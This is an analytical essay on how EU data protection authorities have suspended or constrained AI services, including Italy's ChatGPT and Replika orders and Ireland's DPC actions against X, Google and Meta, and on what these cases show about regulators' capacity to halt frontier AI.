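# What data protection enforcement reveals about regulators' capacity to halt frontier AI

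## What data protection authorities can order an AI company to stop

Every country in the European Union has at least one data protection authority, an independent public body that enforces privacy law. Since 2023 several authorities have applied that law to AI developers, in some cases by fining them. Italy's authority, the Garante, suspended ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises most of the large US technology companies for the whole EU, has pressed several companies to keep certain data out of their training data.

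Legislators created data protection authorities to protect privacy rather than to control AI. Their cases matter outside privacy law because they are among the few times any regulator has tried to stop an advanced AI system at short notice. People who worry about catastrophic risk (very large-scale harm, for example from AI-aided attacks or systems that escape human control) often want governments to be able to halt a frontier system, meaning a model at or near the most capable level of its time, or a service built on one. People disagree about how much we can learn from the European cases about governments' ability to do this, partly because they mean different things by "halt" and "capacity".

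### Whom the law covers

The law behind all of these cases is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It covers almost anything a company does with personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, a location, an online identifier or a remark about someone's health. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of the DPC's own work on AI, begins its definition of "processing" with "Doing something with the personal data". For an AI developer, processing includes collecting web pages that mention people, storing the text, training a model on it, and handling whatever users later type into the product.

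The GDPR can apply to companies based outside Europe. Article 3(1) covers any company that processes data in the context of an establishment in the EU, even if the computers are elsewhere. Article 3(2) covers companies with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, including free services such as a chatbot, or monitor how those people behave. This is how the Garante could address an order to OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, in 2023.

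A data protection authority can order an AI company to stop processing personal data in ways that break the GDPR, but it cannot stop a model just because the model is dangerous. In the ChatGPT case, Italy's Garante found that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate statements about people, and had no check on users' ages (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*).

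The issue that comes up most often with training is the legal basis for using personal data. Many developers rely on "legitimate interests" (Article 6), which needs no consent but requires the company's interest to outweigh the rights of the people concerned. In November 2026, Belgium's Autorité de protection des données issued a decision on an app for building custom chatbots, which it did not name (*L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*). The authority accepted that the company could rely on legitimate interests to train on ordinary conversations, but held that it needed explicit consent to train on those about sensitive subjects such as health, sexual orientation or religion.

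Legislators may soon change what authorities can order AI companies to stop. In October 2026 the EU's national governments agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new article would expressly allow developers to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments would keep the current definition of personal data. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its own position until February 2027.

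### The powers, from mildest to harshest

Article 58 of the GDPR lists the authorities' powers, and Article 83 sets the fines. Under the milder powers, an authority can demand any information it needs from a company, audit the company, and enter its premises to inspect equipment, subject to national procedural law. It can also warn a company that processing the company intends to start would probably break the law. The warning isn't binding, but a company that ignores it will have trouble claiming later that it didn't know. If an infringement has already happened, the authority can issue a reprimand, which is a formal rebuke.

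An authority can also order a company to comply, telling it what to fix and by when. The company can keep operating in the meantime. The Belgian authority gave the chatbot app four months, after which each of two breaches would incur a penalty of €1,000 a day. A full year of defiance would cost €730,000, which might deter a small app maker but would be negligible for a frontier developer.

The closest thing authorities have to a power to shut down an AI service is the limitation order. Article 58(2)(f) lets them impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The order applies to data processing, not products, but it can stop a chatbot entirely because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. When the Garante limited the processing of data about people in Italy, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT for users there. Authorities can also suspend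 data flows to a country outside the EU.

An authority can also order a company to erase personal data. This is much harder for a trained model than for a database, because the data has shaped the model's internal numbers and is no longer in a file that someone can delete. The European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that authorities might in some circumstances order a company to erase the model itself, if that was proportionate. In principle, this is probably the most drastic measure available against a developer.

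The GDPR sets two bands of fines. Breaches of the more administrative duties carry a maximum of €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights, the maximum is €20 million or 4%, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million. Disobeying a limitation order also falls in the higher band, so the GDPR's own penalty for a company that ignores one is a fine, though Article 84 leaves member states to add other penalties.

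A fine alone does not stop a company from processing data, although fines get most of the attention. The privacy association IAPP, reporting on a talk by Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, observed that an order to stop processing may affect a company at least as much as a fine.

The powers also differ in how much an authority has to establish before using them. It can demand information or issue a warning early on, and it can impose a temporary limitation while it is still investigating. The Garante's order against ChatGPT took effect the moment OpenAI received it, and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done in response. Reprimands, orders to comply, permanent bans and fines require a finding that the company broke the law, and orders to erase data usually do too. Reaching that finding can take years. According to the Irish High Court judge Mulcahy (2025),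 in *[2025] IEHC 619*, the DPC began its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of user data to China in September 2021. In 2025 the DPC imposed fines totalling €530 million and ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers, but the suspension was to take effect only six months after the decision.

### Which authority may act

Each authority has power within its own country (Article 55). If every authority could separately pursue a company that operates across the EU, the company might face some thirty conflicting orders. To avoid this, Article 56 gives cross-border cases to a lead authority, the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. The lead is very often the DPC because so many US technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

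A lead authority cannot decide such a case alone. Under Article 60, it must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which has one month to decide, extendable by another month, and two more weeks if it still cannot agree. The lead authority then has up to a month to issue the final decision. A contested case can take about four and a half months after the draft is sent, and the GDPR sets no general deadline for producing the draft.

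That will change with a regulation on cross-border procedure that applies from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). The regulation gives lead authorities 12 months to issue a draft decision in most cases. *A missed opportunity for enforcement*, by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the deadline but complained that lead authorities keep too much discretion. Even if every authority meets the deadline, this process for deciding whether a company broke the law will be much too slow for an emergency.

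A national authority can act without waiting for a lead authority in two ways. The first arises by accident, when a company has no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority. Any national authority can then act against it directly. OpenAI was in that position in March 2023, and its case passed to Ireland after it set up a base in Dublin.

The second is the urgency procedure in Article 66. In exceptional circumstances, an authority that is not the lead may skip the consultation and immediately adopt measures that apply only on its own territory and for no more than three months. For longer-lasting measures, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must take within two weeks by simple majority. If another authority fails to answer a formal request for help within a month, urgency is presumed under Article 61, and the requesting authority does not have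 to prove it.

In a case that predates the AI disputes, the Hamburg authority provisionally banned Facebook on 10 May 2021 from using the data of WhatsApp users in Germany for its own purposes, JD Supra reported. The DPC was the lead authority, but Hamburg acted anyway and then took the case to the Board. In its first urgent binding decision, described in SCL's *EDPB adopts urgent binding decision regarding Facebook Ireland case* (2021), the Board declined to order final measures. Hamburg could act quickly on its own, but it needed the other authorities' agreement to make the ban last or extend it beyond Germany.

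Irish law gives the DPC another way to stop processing, which matters because the DPC is the lead authority for many companies. Under section 134 of Revised Acts' *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), the consolidated text of the Irish statute, the DPC can ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. Normally it must notify the company first. If it thinks the processing must stop immediately, it can apply without the company present, supported by a sworn statement. The court can then grant an interim order for up to seven working days. The order binds the company as soon as the company is notified of it. Someone from the DPC can give that notice by telling the company in person and producing a copy.

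The DPC first used section 134 in August 2024, against the social network X, over the training of X's AI system Grok. Kelly and O'Shea report that the DPC described it as the first such action by any lead authority. X agreed to suspend the processing after the DPC applied to the court. According to DataGuidance, the agreement covered the public posts of European users between 7 May and 1 August 2024.

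### What a halt can stop

"Stopping an AI system" can mean at least five different things, and most of the confusion in this area comes from sliding between them.

1. *A service in one country.* The company turns away users in that country, usually by geoblocking, which means refusing connections from internet addresses there. The model keeps running for everybody else. ChatGPT in Italy is the standard example.
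2. *One use of data.* The company keeps its product and goes on training, but without certain material. In November 2026, for instance, X stopped training on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. The DPC had asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).
3. *A training run.* The developer stops building the model. Privacy law gets at this only through the data, so a developer that can replace or filter out the disputed data can continue the run.
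4. *A model everywhere.* Nobody can use the model through its developer, in any country. The US government brought this about for two frontier models with an order in June 2026.
5. *A developer's internal use.* The company's own staff and automated systems stop running the model. A developer can withdraw a model from the public and still use it for research or to write code, and the GDPR bears on that only so far as the work involves personal data and the company falls under Article 3.

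These orders are hard to rank from weakest to strongest. Stopping one use of data across the EU may affect more people than suspending a service in one country, and banning a public service does not address a risk that arises inside the developer's offices.

### What "capacity" consists of

A regulator's capacity to stop an activity includes legal authority, speed and reach. Legal authority is whether any law lets the regulator order that particular stop. Speed, in the examples above, ranges from immediate effect on receipt to more than three years. Reach is how much of the activity an order affects. It depends on borders and on who holds the model, since an order to a developer does little about open weights, model files that anyone can download and run without the developer's help.

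Durability is whether the stop survives an appeal, an expiry date or a change in politics. In Ireland, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, an appeal automatically suspends a fine, but an order to stop stays in force unless a court suspends it. In TikTok's case, the High Court suspended the order.

An authority has to find out what a company is doing before it can object, and afterwards whether the company has stopped. This is the least discussed component of its power to stop a company. Anyone can check whether a website loads in Rome, but it is much harder for an outsider to see whether a developer has left a set of messages out of its training data. In December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train on private communications. The DPC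 promised to make sure they kept to this, which will presumably require it either to inspect their training pipelines or to rely on their assurances.

An authority can be strong on one of these and weak on another. In 2023 the Garante acted quickly and got a visible result, but its reach was limited to Italy. The DPC can reach the whole EU as lead authority, but it takes longer.

The table lists the main recent actions alongside the Italian order against ChatGPT. The Garante also restricted the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. After the DPC raised concerns, Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023, and Meta postponed training on Europeans' posts in June 2024.

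| Date | Authority | Company | What stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Garante | OpenAI | ChatGPT in Italy, under a temporary limitation order | Liguori and Foco |
| 8 August 2024 (announced) | DPC | X | Training Grok on certain public posts by European users, by agreement after a court application | DataGuidance |
| November 2026 | DPC | X | Training on information about third parties gathered by Grok Bot, at the DPC's request | EconoTimes |
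| 17 November 2026 | Belgian authority | Unnamed chatbot app | Nothing at once; four months to bring training on sensitive data into line | Autorité de protection des données |
| 4 December 2026 (announced) | DPC | Several unnamed companies | Plans to train on private communications, by commitment and without an order | Data Protection Commission |

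## The view that regulators can stop a service in days

The most optimistic reading of the European record is that governments can already stop an AI service, and that Italy showed this in spring 2023. The Garante, a privacy regulator with no special powers over AI, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT became unavailable there within about a day and returned four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to training and a question about users' ages. On this view, a regulator whose job was to prevent catastrophic harm could also stop a service.

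### From the leak to the order

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of ChatGPT Plus subscribers. OpenAI fixed the bug that day and emailed everyone whose data might have leaked, including 440 people in Italy, according to a later decision on the case by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024).

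OpenAI reported the leak to the Irish DPC on 23 March but not to the Garante, which learned of it from the press. The company later said it had been about to set up an Irish subsidiary and had assumed the DPC would tell the other authorities. The DPC sent OpenAI questions about the leak on 13 April. By then the Garante had halted the service and published its terms for restoring it.

The Garante issued its order, no. 112, on 30 March, ten days after the leak. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* reproduces the text in two machine translations. The order is short and mentions media coverage of ChatGPT but not the leak. It lists the faults in OpenAI's handling of data and limits the processing from the moment OpenAI receives it, while the investigation continues. The authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone, under an internal rule for cases too urgent to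 wait for a board meeting. The four-member board had to ratify it at a meeting within 30 days or it would lapse, and the board did so on 8 April.

On the mailing list of Nexa (2023), an internet research centre in Turin, Carlo Blengino complained that the order gave no reasons for its extraordinary urgency. This seems fair, since ChatGPT had been open to the public for four months and the faults the order listed were not new. But the complaint also shows that the Garante needed only one signature and a set of findings to act, most of which anyone could have made by reading OpenAI's website and opening an account.

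The Garante announced the order on Friday 31 March. OpenAI said the same day that it had disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy, Fortune (2023) reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). (The Garante is independent of the government, some of whose members criticised the order.)

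### What the order required and what OpenAI chose

The order required OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT but did not specify how. OpenAI chose to geoblock the country. It also gave refunds, which the order did not require, to Italian users who had bought a ChatGPT Plus subscription in March, as DT Next reported.

OpenAI complied promptly, but not ahead of its deadline. The 20 days that Fortune said the company had to comply were only the deadline for reporting back.

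Geoblocking, the obvious way to comply, did only part of what the order required. The limitation covered everyone in Italy whose data ChatGPT processed, including people who had never used it but whose details OpenAI had collected from the web for training. With Italian connections blocked, ChatGPT could still produce a false statement about someone in Milan for a user in Paris. The Garante did not object to this in its next order. In practice, the order led OpenAI only to stop serving Italy, and some users got around the block with VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country.

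### What the Garante demanded and what it got

The two sides started talking almost at once. OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its senior managers spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April. In letters on 6 and 7 April, the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the limitation. On 11 April the board replied with order no. 114, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023), which set nine conditions. The board would suspend the limitation as soon as OpenAI met the first seven, which were due by 30 April.

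OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met all seven demands in order no. 114, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. The table compares the demands with what OpenAI did, as the Garante later described it.

| Demand | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data | 30 April | Published an explanation in its privacy policy and help pages |
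| 2. Let people, including non-users, object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added an online form for people in Europe |
| 3. Let people have false information about them corrected or, if that is impossible, erased | 30 April | Took requests by email or form, but said it was still researching correction |
| 4. Show the privacy notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and sign-up pages, and in a window for returning users |
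| 5. Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Relied on legitimate interests instead |
| 6. Let users object to training on their conversations | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask users' ages and turn away minors | 30 April | Turned away under-13s, but admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who stated that a parent had consented |
| 8. Plan a proper age verification system, to start by 30 September | 31 May | Listed options on 31 May and chose a supplier on 29 September |
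| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Published newspaper notices and an interview without the Garante's agreement |

This is a substantial list for four weeks' work. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* noted that the Garante had asked for several of the tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI made them available across Europe.

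The Garante settled for less than it had asked on at least two points. It had demanded an age gate that excluded minors but accepted one that let teenagers in without verifying what they said. It had also demanded a way to correct false statements, but OpenAI's revised privacy notice warned that the "technical complexity" of its models might make correction impossible, in which case people should ask for deletion. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), which pointed this out, admired the "lightning speed" of the changes but thought they left open the basic questions of whether OpenAI had collected its existing training data lawfully and whether it would delete any of that data when someone objected.

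The remaining two conditions took longer. OpenAI hired Yoti, an outside company, to verify users' ages by estimating them from a selfie or checking an identity document. Yoti's estimates were off by 1.79 years on average, which is accurate enough to identify most ten-year-olds but will misclassify many users close to a cut-off.

The information campaign went badly. On 15 May, OpenAI told the Garante that it had placed notices in two newspapers, *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and that its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had given an interview to one of them. It also proposed making an educational video with the Garante. Three days later, the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages. In June, the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.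 It eventually concluded that OpenAI had never carried out the campaign, and cited this as one of the grounds for its €15 million fine in 2024, which a Rome court has since annulled.

### Why OpenAI had good reason to obey

OpenAI gave up little by complying. It lost one national market for four weeks, when its only consumer subscription was two months old. The rest of the world could still use ChatGPT, and OpenAI could keep developing its models. To restore the service, OpenAI added web pages, forms and a question about the user's date of birth, but it did not have to retrain or withdraw a model.

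OpenAI had also already started some of the legal work. By its own account, it began documenting its legal basis for training in January 2023, finished a first draft on 24 February, and amended its privacy policy on 14 March. This did not satisfy the Garante, because a company is supposed to settle its legal basis before it starts collecting data. Still, the drafts probably helped OpenAI meet the April deadline.

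Defying the order would have been much more expensive than obeying it. L'Unione Sarda's *The Guarantor blocks ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million, and in the order the regulator also warned of criminal penalties under Article 170 of Italy's privacy code. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, so a month's lost fees would have come close to the maximum fine only if OpenAI had about a million paying subscribers in Italy, which is very unlikely so soon after launch.

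OpenAI probably faced a larger risk elsewhere in Europe. It still had no lead authority, and the authorities in Spain, Poland, France and parts of Germany opened their own inquiries that spring. Openly defying the Garante would have encouraged the others to issue orders too. It would also have made a poor first impression on the DPC, which OpenAI hoped would soon become its lead authority.

### The earlier order against Replika

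The Garante had used the same power eight weeks earlier against a much smaller company. Luka, based in San Francisco, develops Replika, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, therapist or romantic partner. After press reports and its own tests, the Garante concluded that Replika had no working age check and gave children sexually explicit replies. On 2 February 2023 Stanzione signed an urgent order limiting the processing of data about people in Italy. Luka blocked Italian access to the app and the website, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

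Luka took much longer to return than OpenAI did. On 31 March and again on 26 April, the company asked the Garante to lift the limitation, and the two sides met on 31 May. On 22 June the Garante agreed to suspend the order on six conditions, including an age gate and a "cooling-off period" to prevent children who had been turned away from immediately retrying with a different date of birth. Luka wrote on 14 July that it had met all six. By then, the limitation had been in force for more than five months since the original order.

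When the Garante tested Replika again for its final decision, in April 2025, it found the age check easy to defeat. A child could sign up with a false date of birth and then change it to the real one without losing access. The cooling-off period didn't work in a browser's private mode if the child entered a new email address, even a nonexistent one. Luka had also promised software that would recognise children from how they wrote, but in the tests Replika asked about age only when a user plainly said they were a minor.

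In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and ordered it to fix the remaining faults within 30 days. IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* (2025) describes this as reaffirming the ban, but the Garante imposed only the fine and the order. The Garante also opened a new inquiry into how Luka trains the underlying model. Its announcement of the fine, *AI* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025), lists an appeal as pending.

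The Replika case supports the optimistic view by showing that ChatGPT's withdrawal from Italy was not a one-off. Two companies received the same kind of order within two months, and both withdrew. The aftermath is less encouraging, because although the Garante could see immediately that Replika was offline, it took another two years to establish that the promised safeguards didn't work.

### The argument, premise by premise

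The argument from these cases to dangerous AI systems has four premises:

1. A mid-sized national authority ordered the stop by itself, without waiting for anyone else.
2. The company obeyed at once.
3. The company changed its product within a month.
4. A regulator with a clear mandate over dangerous AI could be given the same powers, and would have a stronger reason to use them.

If all four are true, such a regulator could stop a dangerous system within days.

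Timing helped the Garante act alone. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2026). The DPC did not formally recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. If it had done so a year earlier, the DPC would have been the lead authority, and the Garante would have had to use the urgency procedure, with its three-month limit.

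That would have been enough for ChatGPT, since the Garante's order covered only Italy and OpenAI was back in four weeks, but not for Replika. In May 2023, Luka argued that it had an establishment in the Netherlands and that the Dutch authority should therefore take the lead. The Garante rejected this because Luka had offered no evidence and had not even named the Dutch company. A better-prepared developer might have won the point. So the premise holds only in part. A national authority can still act alone against a company with a European base, but only in exceptional circumstances and not for long. A regulator worried about catastrophic risk should find it easier to show exceptional circumstances than one worried about a missing privacy notice.

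The Garante's modest size hardly mattered at the start, because it needed so little to issue an order. Its size may have slowed the final decisions, which took 19 months for ChatGPT and 26 months for Replika.

The premise that companies obey at once is the best supported, though only for a particular kind of order. Both companies ran consumer services and could comply by blocking connections from one country, which outsiders could easily observe. Neither case shows whether a company would obey an order that is burdensome to follow or easy to disobey in secret. Some companies also refuse to obey. The Chinese developer DeepSeek rejected the Garante's authority in 2025.

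OpenAI changed its website and terms within a month, but it did not change the models behind ChatGPT or the main method of training them. In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it could not rule out personal information in its training data, because the models needed it to learn how language works. A dangerous capability would be a property of the model itself, so removing it could take far longer than adding a form, and it is possible that no one would know how.

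Someone defending the argument could reasonably drop this premise, because in an emergency the regulator needs the system to stop, and the repair can take as long as it takes. But the halt might then have to last for months or years, and obeying would no longer be the small burden that did so much to make OpenAI cooperate.

Legislators could copy the limitation order into an AI safety law, including the rule that lets an authority act before it has finished investigating, because nothing about the order is specific to privacy. But evidence would be harder to get. The Garante could see for itself that ChatGPT had no age check, while it is much harder to establish from outside the company whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A regulator would need either expert testers with access to the model or a law that let it act on suspicion.

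The order also only took a service away from the public in one country. That might be sufficient for a danger that comes from people in Italy using a chatbot, but it left OpenAI free to build the next model. The order therefore did much less than the moratorium on generative AI that Elon Musk had been calling for, though Lucio Scudiero suggested in *Il Foglio* the day after OpenAI withdrew that Stanzione had in effect granted it (Scudiero (2023), in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*).

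### Whether OpenAI's compliance was voluntary

One objection is that OpenAI, not the Garante, stopped ChatGPT. The company chose to cooperate because it wanted to keep its Italian users and was planning a European headquarters. On this view, the episode is evidence of OpenAI's commercial interests in 2023 and only weak evidence of the Garante's power.

The simplest answer is that most law works this way. Regulators rarely have to force companies to comply, because companies can foresee the consequences of disobeying. The more useful question is whether OpenAI would have done the same things without the order. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which is otherwise scathing about the enforcement record, argues that it would not. The paper credits the Garante's order and the investigations that followed with the new privacy notice, the opt-out and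 the age checks, and with helping to push OpenAI to establish itself in Europe.

The last of these claims is doubtful, at least for the Garante, since OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary before the order and told the authority that it had planned to do so before the leak. Some of the privacy paperwork might also have appeared eventually without the order. The age gate is the clearest example of a change the order produced, because OpenAI had run ChatGPT for four months without one and added it within four weeks of losing access to Italy.

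OpenAI's record on the nine conditions suggests that the block was part of the reason it complied. It had to meet seven of them before it could return to Italy, and it met them, or came close enough to satisfy the Garante, two days before the deadline. The other two fell due after the service was back. OpenAI chose its age verification supplier one day before the system was supposed to start, and it never ran an information campaign that the Garante would accept. If goodwill alone had driven the company, we might expect it to have handled the campaign as promptly as the rest. The evidence is thin, because the campaign was also the vaguest demand and the only one whose content needed the Garante's approval.

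The objection is right about where the Garante's leverage came from. OpenAI valued the Italian market, and the wider European one, more than it minded adding some forms and an age gate. A regulator that asked a developer to withdraw its most profitable model for a year would be demanding much more, and in a country the size of Italy the developer might give up the market instead. People in that country would then lose the service, but the developer would not have to change the model.

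## The view that supervision achieves more than bans

The Garante stopped ChatGPT four months after its public launch. Ireland's DPC prefers to deal with companies before launch, and it has made the fullest case that this works better. When it published the review of its AI work in September 2026, it called early engagement with regulators "the most effective path" to innovation that respects privacy (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

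On this view, regulators do better to intervene before launch, when a company can fairly easily change what data it collects or how it informs people. Data left out of training never has to be removed from the model. The authority also learns things from talks that it could not find out alone. The Garante worked largely from OpenAI's website, whereas the DPC has read thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and technical documents that companies gave it. A change that the DPC obtains as lead authority usually applies across the EU, and a company that has agreed to the change has no order to appeal against.

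### How supervision works

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) uses "supervision" to mean monitoring and advising companies outside complaints and formal inquiries. It describes this as a "voluntary, engagement-driven model" that lets its staff influence a product before the company starts processing personal data. A specialist unit supervises the multinational technology companies.

In 2025 the DPC held 1,222 supervision engagements on all subjects, 498 of them concerning multinational technology companies, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. The DPC initiated 57% and companies 43%, so "voluntary" engagement does not depend on companies making the first approach.

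The company then explains what it plans to build and submits its documents. These typically include a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. If the company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, it should also have a written assessment of that basis. DPC staff review the documents and recommend changes, and most AI engagements end after these recommendations.

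Recommendations do not bind the company, which can launch anyway. The DPC does not license products either. The law requires a company to consult its authority beforehand only when the company's own assessment finds a high risk that the company cannot reduce (Article 36 GDPR).

If a company refuses to change its plans, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can advise it to postpone the launch, open a formal inquiry that may end in a fine or a ban, or ask the High Court for an urgent order. In its application for an international privacy award, *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), the DPC counts both the advice to postpone and the court applications as part of its engagement approach. The DPC's own version of the view therefore includes orders as well as talks, but holds that talks should come first and that most companies will not need an order.

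Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, including some from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, X and DeepSeek. Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, told a conference in Dublin that AI accounted for a quarter of all the DPC's engagement with companies, and that 79% of this AI engagement concerned generative AI (Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). By mid-2025 the DPC had given ten companies it named, and some others, a total of 97 recommendations for improvements before processing began.

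These figures measure how busy the DPC was, not how much companies changed, but they give some idea of what the talks covered. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency came up in 72% of the supervision function's decisions. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how to evade a detection system. The DPC answered that companies must still explain the processing beforehand, even if they also explain it afterwards. It also objected to notices that were hard to find or that described features people did not use.

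### Google's delay and Meta's pause

The first well-known result came in June 2023 with Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT. Google had opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain in March and in some 180 countries and territories in May, but not in the EU. In June it told the DPC that it intended to launch there within days. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, said the DPC had received neither a detailed briefing nor an impact assessment, and Google postponed the launch.

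Bard opened in the EU on 13 July, about a month later than planned. By then Google had given users more information and more control over their data, and it had agreed to report back to the DPC after three months. The DPC got these concessions without issuing an order, but the Garante's public ban on ChatGPT probably helped. ChatGPT had returned to Italy only six weeks before Bard's launch was postponed, so Google had recently seen what could happen to a chatbot that launched without satisfying a regulator.

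Although supervision had improved the product, the talks also left open whether Google had developed the underlying model lawfully. In September 2024, 14 months after Bard's EU launch, the DPC began a formal inquiry into whether Google had met its obligations before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, the model behind Bard at launch. Finextra's *Google PaLM 2 AI model under scrutiny by Irish watchdog* linked the inquiry to the duty to carry out an impact assessment. By the time the inquiry began, Google had moved its chatbot to newer models.

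Meta's pause lasted much longer. In spring 2024 Meta told Europeans that from 26 June it would train its AI models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, unless they objected. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. On 14 June, after the DPC asked it to wait, Meta announced it would pause the plan across the EU, but said this would set back European innovation.

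Before Meta began the training in late May 2025, the DPC obtained an opinion from the European Data Protection Board on how the GDPR applies to AI models, and Meta revised its plan. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta gave people clearer notices and a better way to object, removed identifying details from the data, and filtered the model's output. The DPC required Meta to report in autumn 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

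The Forum's article overstates the change when it concludes that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. Meta still trained on adults' public posts, relied on legitimate interests, and left it to people to object instead of asking for their consent, which was the basic arrangement noyb had complained about. The safeguards did make objecting easier, and they should have reduced the amount of personal detail the model could learn and repeat.

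### X and the High Court

X was less cooperative. On 7 May 2024 it began processing its European users' public posts to train Grok, the AI system developed by its sister company xAI. X was already in contact with the DPC, and later said they had been discussing Grok since 2023. X introduced extra safeguards only after months of processing, and not for all users at once.

In August the DPC applied to the High Court for an urgent order. X called the order "unwarranted" and complained that the DPC was singling it out, according to Euronews' *X suspends data processing for AI model after legal complaint* (2024). When the case came before the court on 8 August, X gave an undertaking, a formal promise that a court can enforce. X undertook to suspend training Grok on public posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement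 to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September X agreed to keep to the undertaking permanently, and the court struck out the case.

How much X gave up is not entirely clear. The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) described a broader promise to stop training any of X's AI systems on European users' personal data for the time being. The DPC's wording covers only posts from a fixed period of less than three months, which would have left X free to train on later posts once its safeguards were in place. Either way, Grok stayed online, and X told its EU users that they could keep using it. Neither of the DPC's announcements mentions retraining any model already trained on the posts.

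The Data Protection Commission (2024) published the judge's remarks when the case ended, and they help explain why the DPC went to court. Reynolds found the matter urgent because X was training on data it had collected before the safeguards existed, so the concern was mainly about late safeguards. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, complained at the time that the DPC was acting "around the edges" and avoiding the question of whether X could lawfully train on the posts at all. The Data Protection Commission (2025) formally took up that question in April 2025, when it announced an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

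The X case is the best test of the view because the talks failed. The DPC says it went to court only after "extensive engagement", and by then X had been processing the posts for about three months. X gave way within days of the DPC applying for an order. This suggests that companies heed the DPC's advice partly because they know it can go to court, so a supervisor without that power might get much less from the same talks.

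### The commitments of late 2026

The DPC's most recent interventions concern AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf and may have access to the user's email and messages. People who write to that user may not know that an agent is reading what they send.

X was again among the companies involved. According to EconoTimes, POLITICO broke the story of the Grok Bot suspension in November 2026 and reported that X had already trained on data the agent had gathered about other people, and that the DPC considered this a serious concern. X had suspended the use of one source of data, and nothing in the reports suggests that it stopped training Grok. The German site Hardwareluxx nevertheless reported in its headline that the Irish authority had stopped Grok's training (Gerke, in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*).

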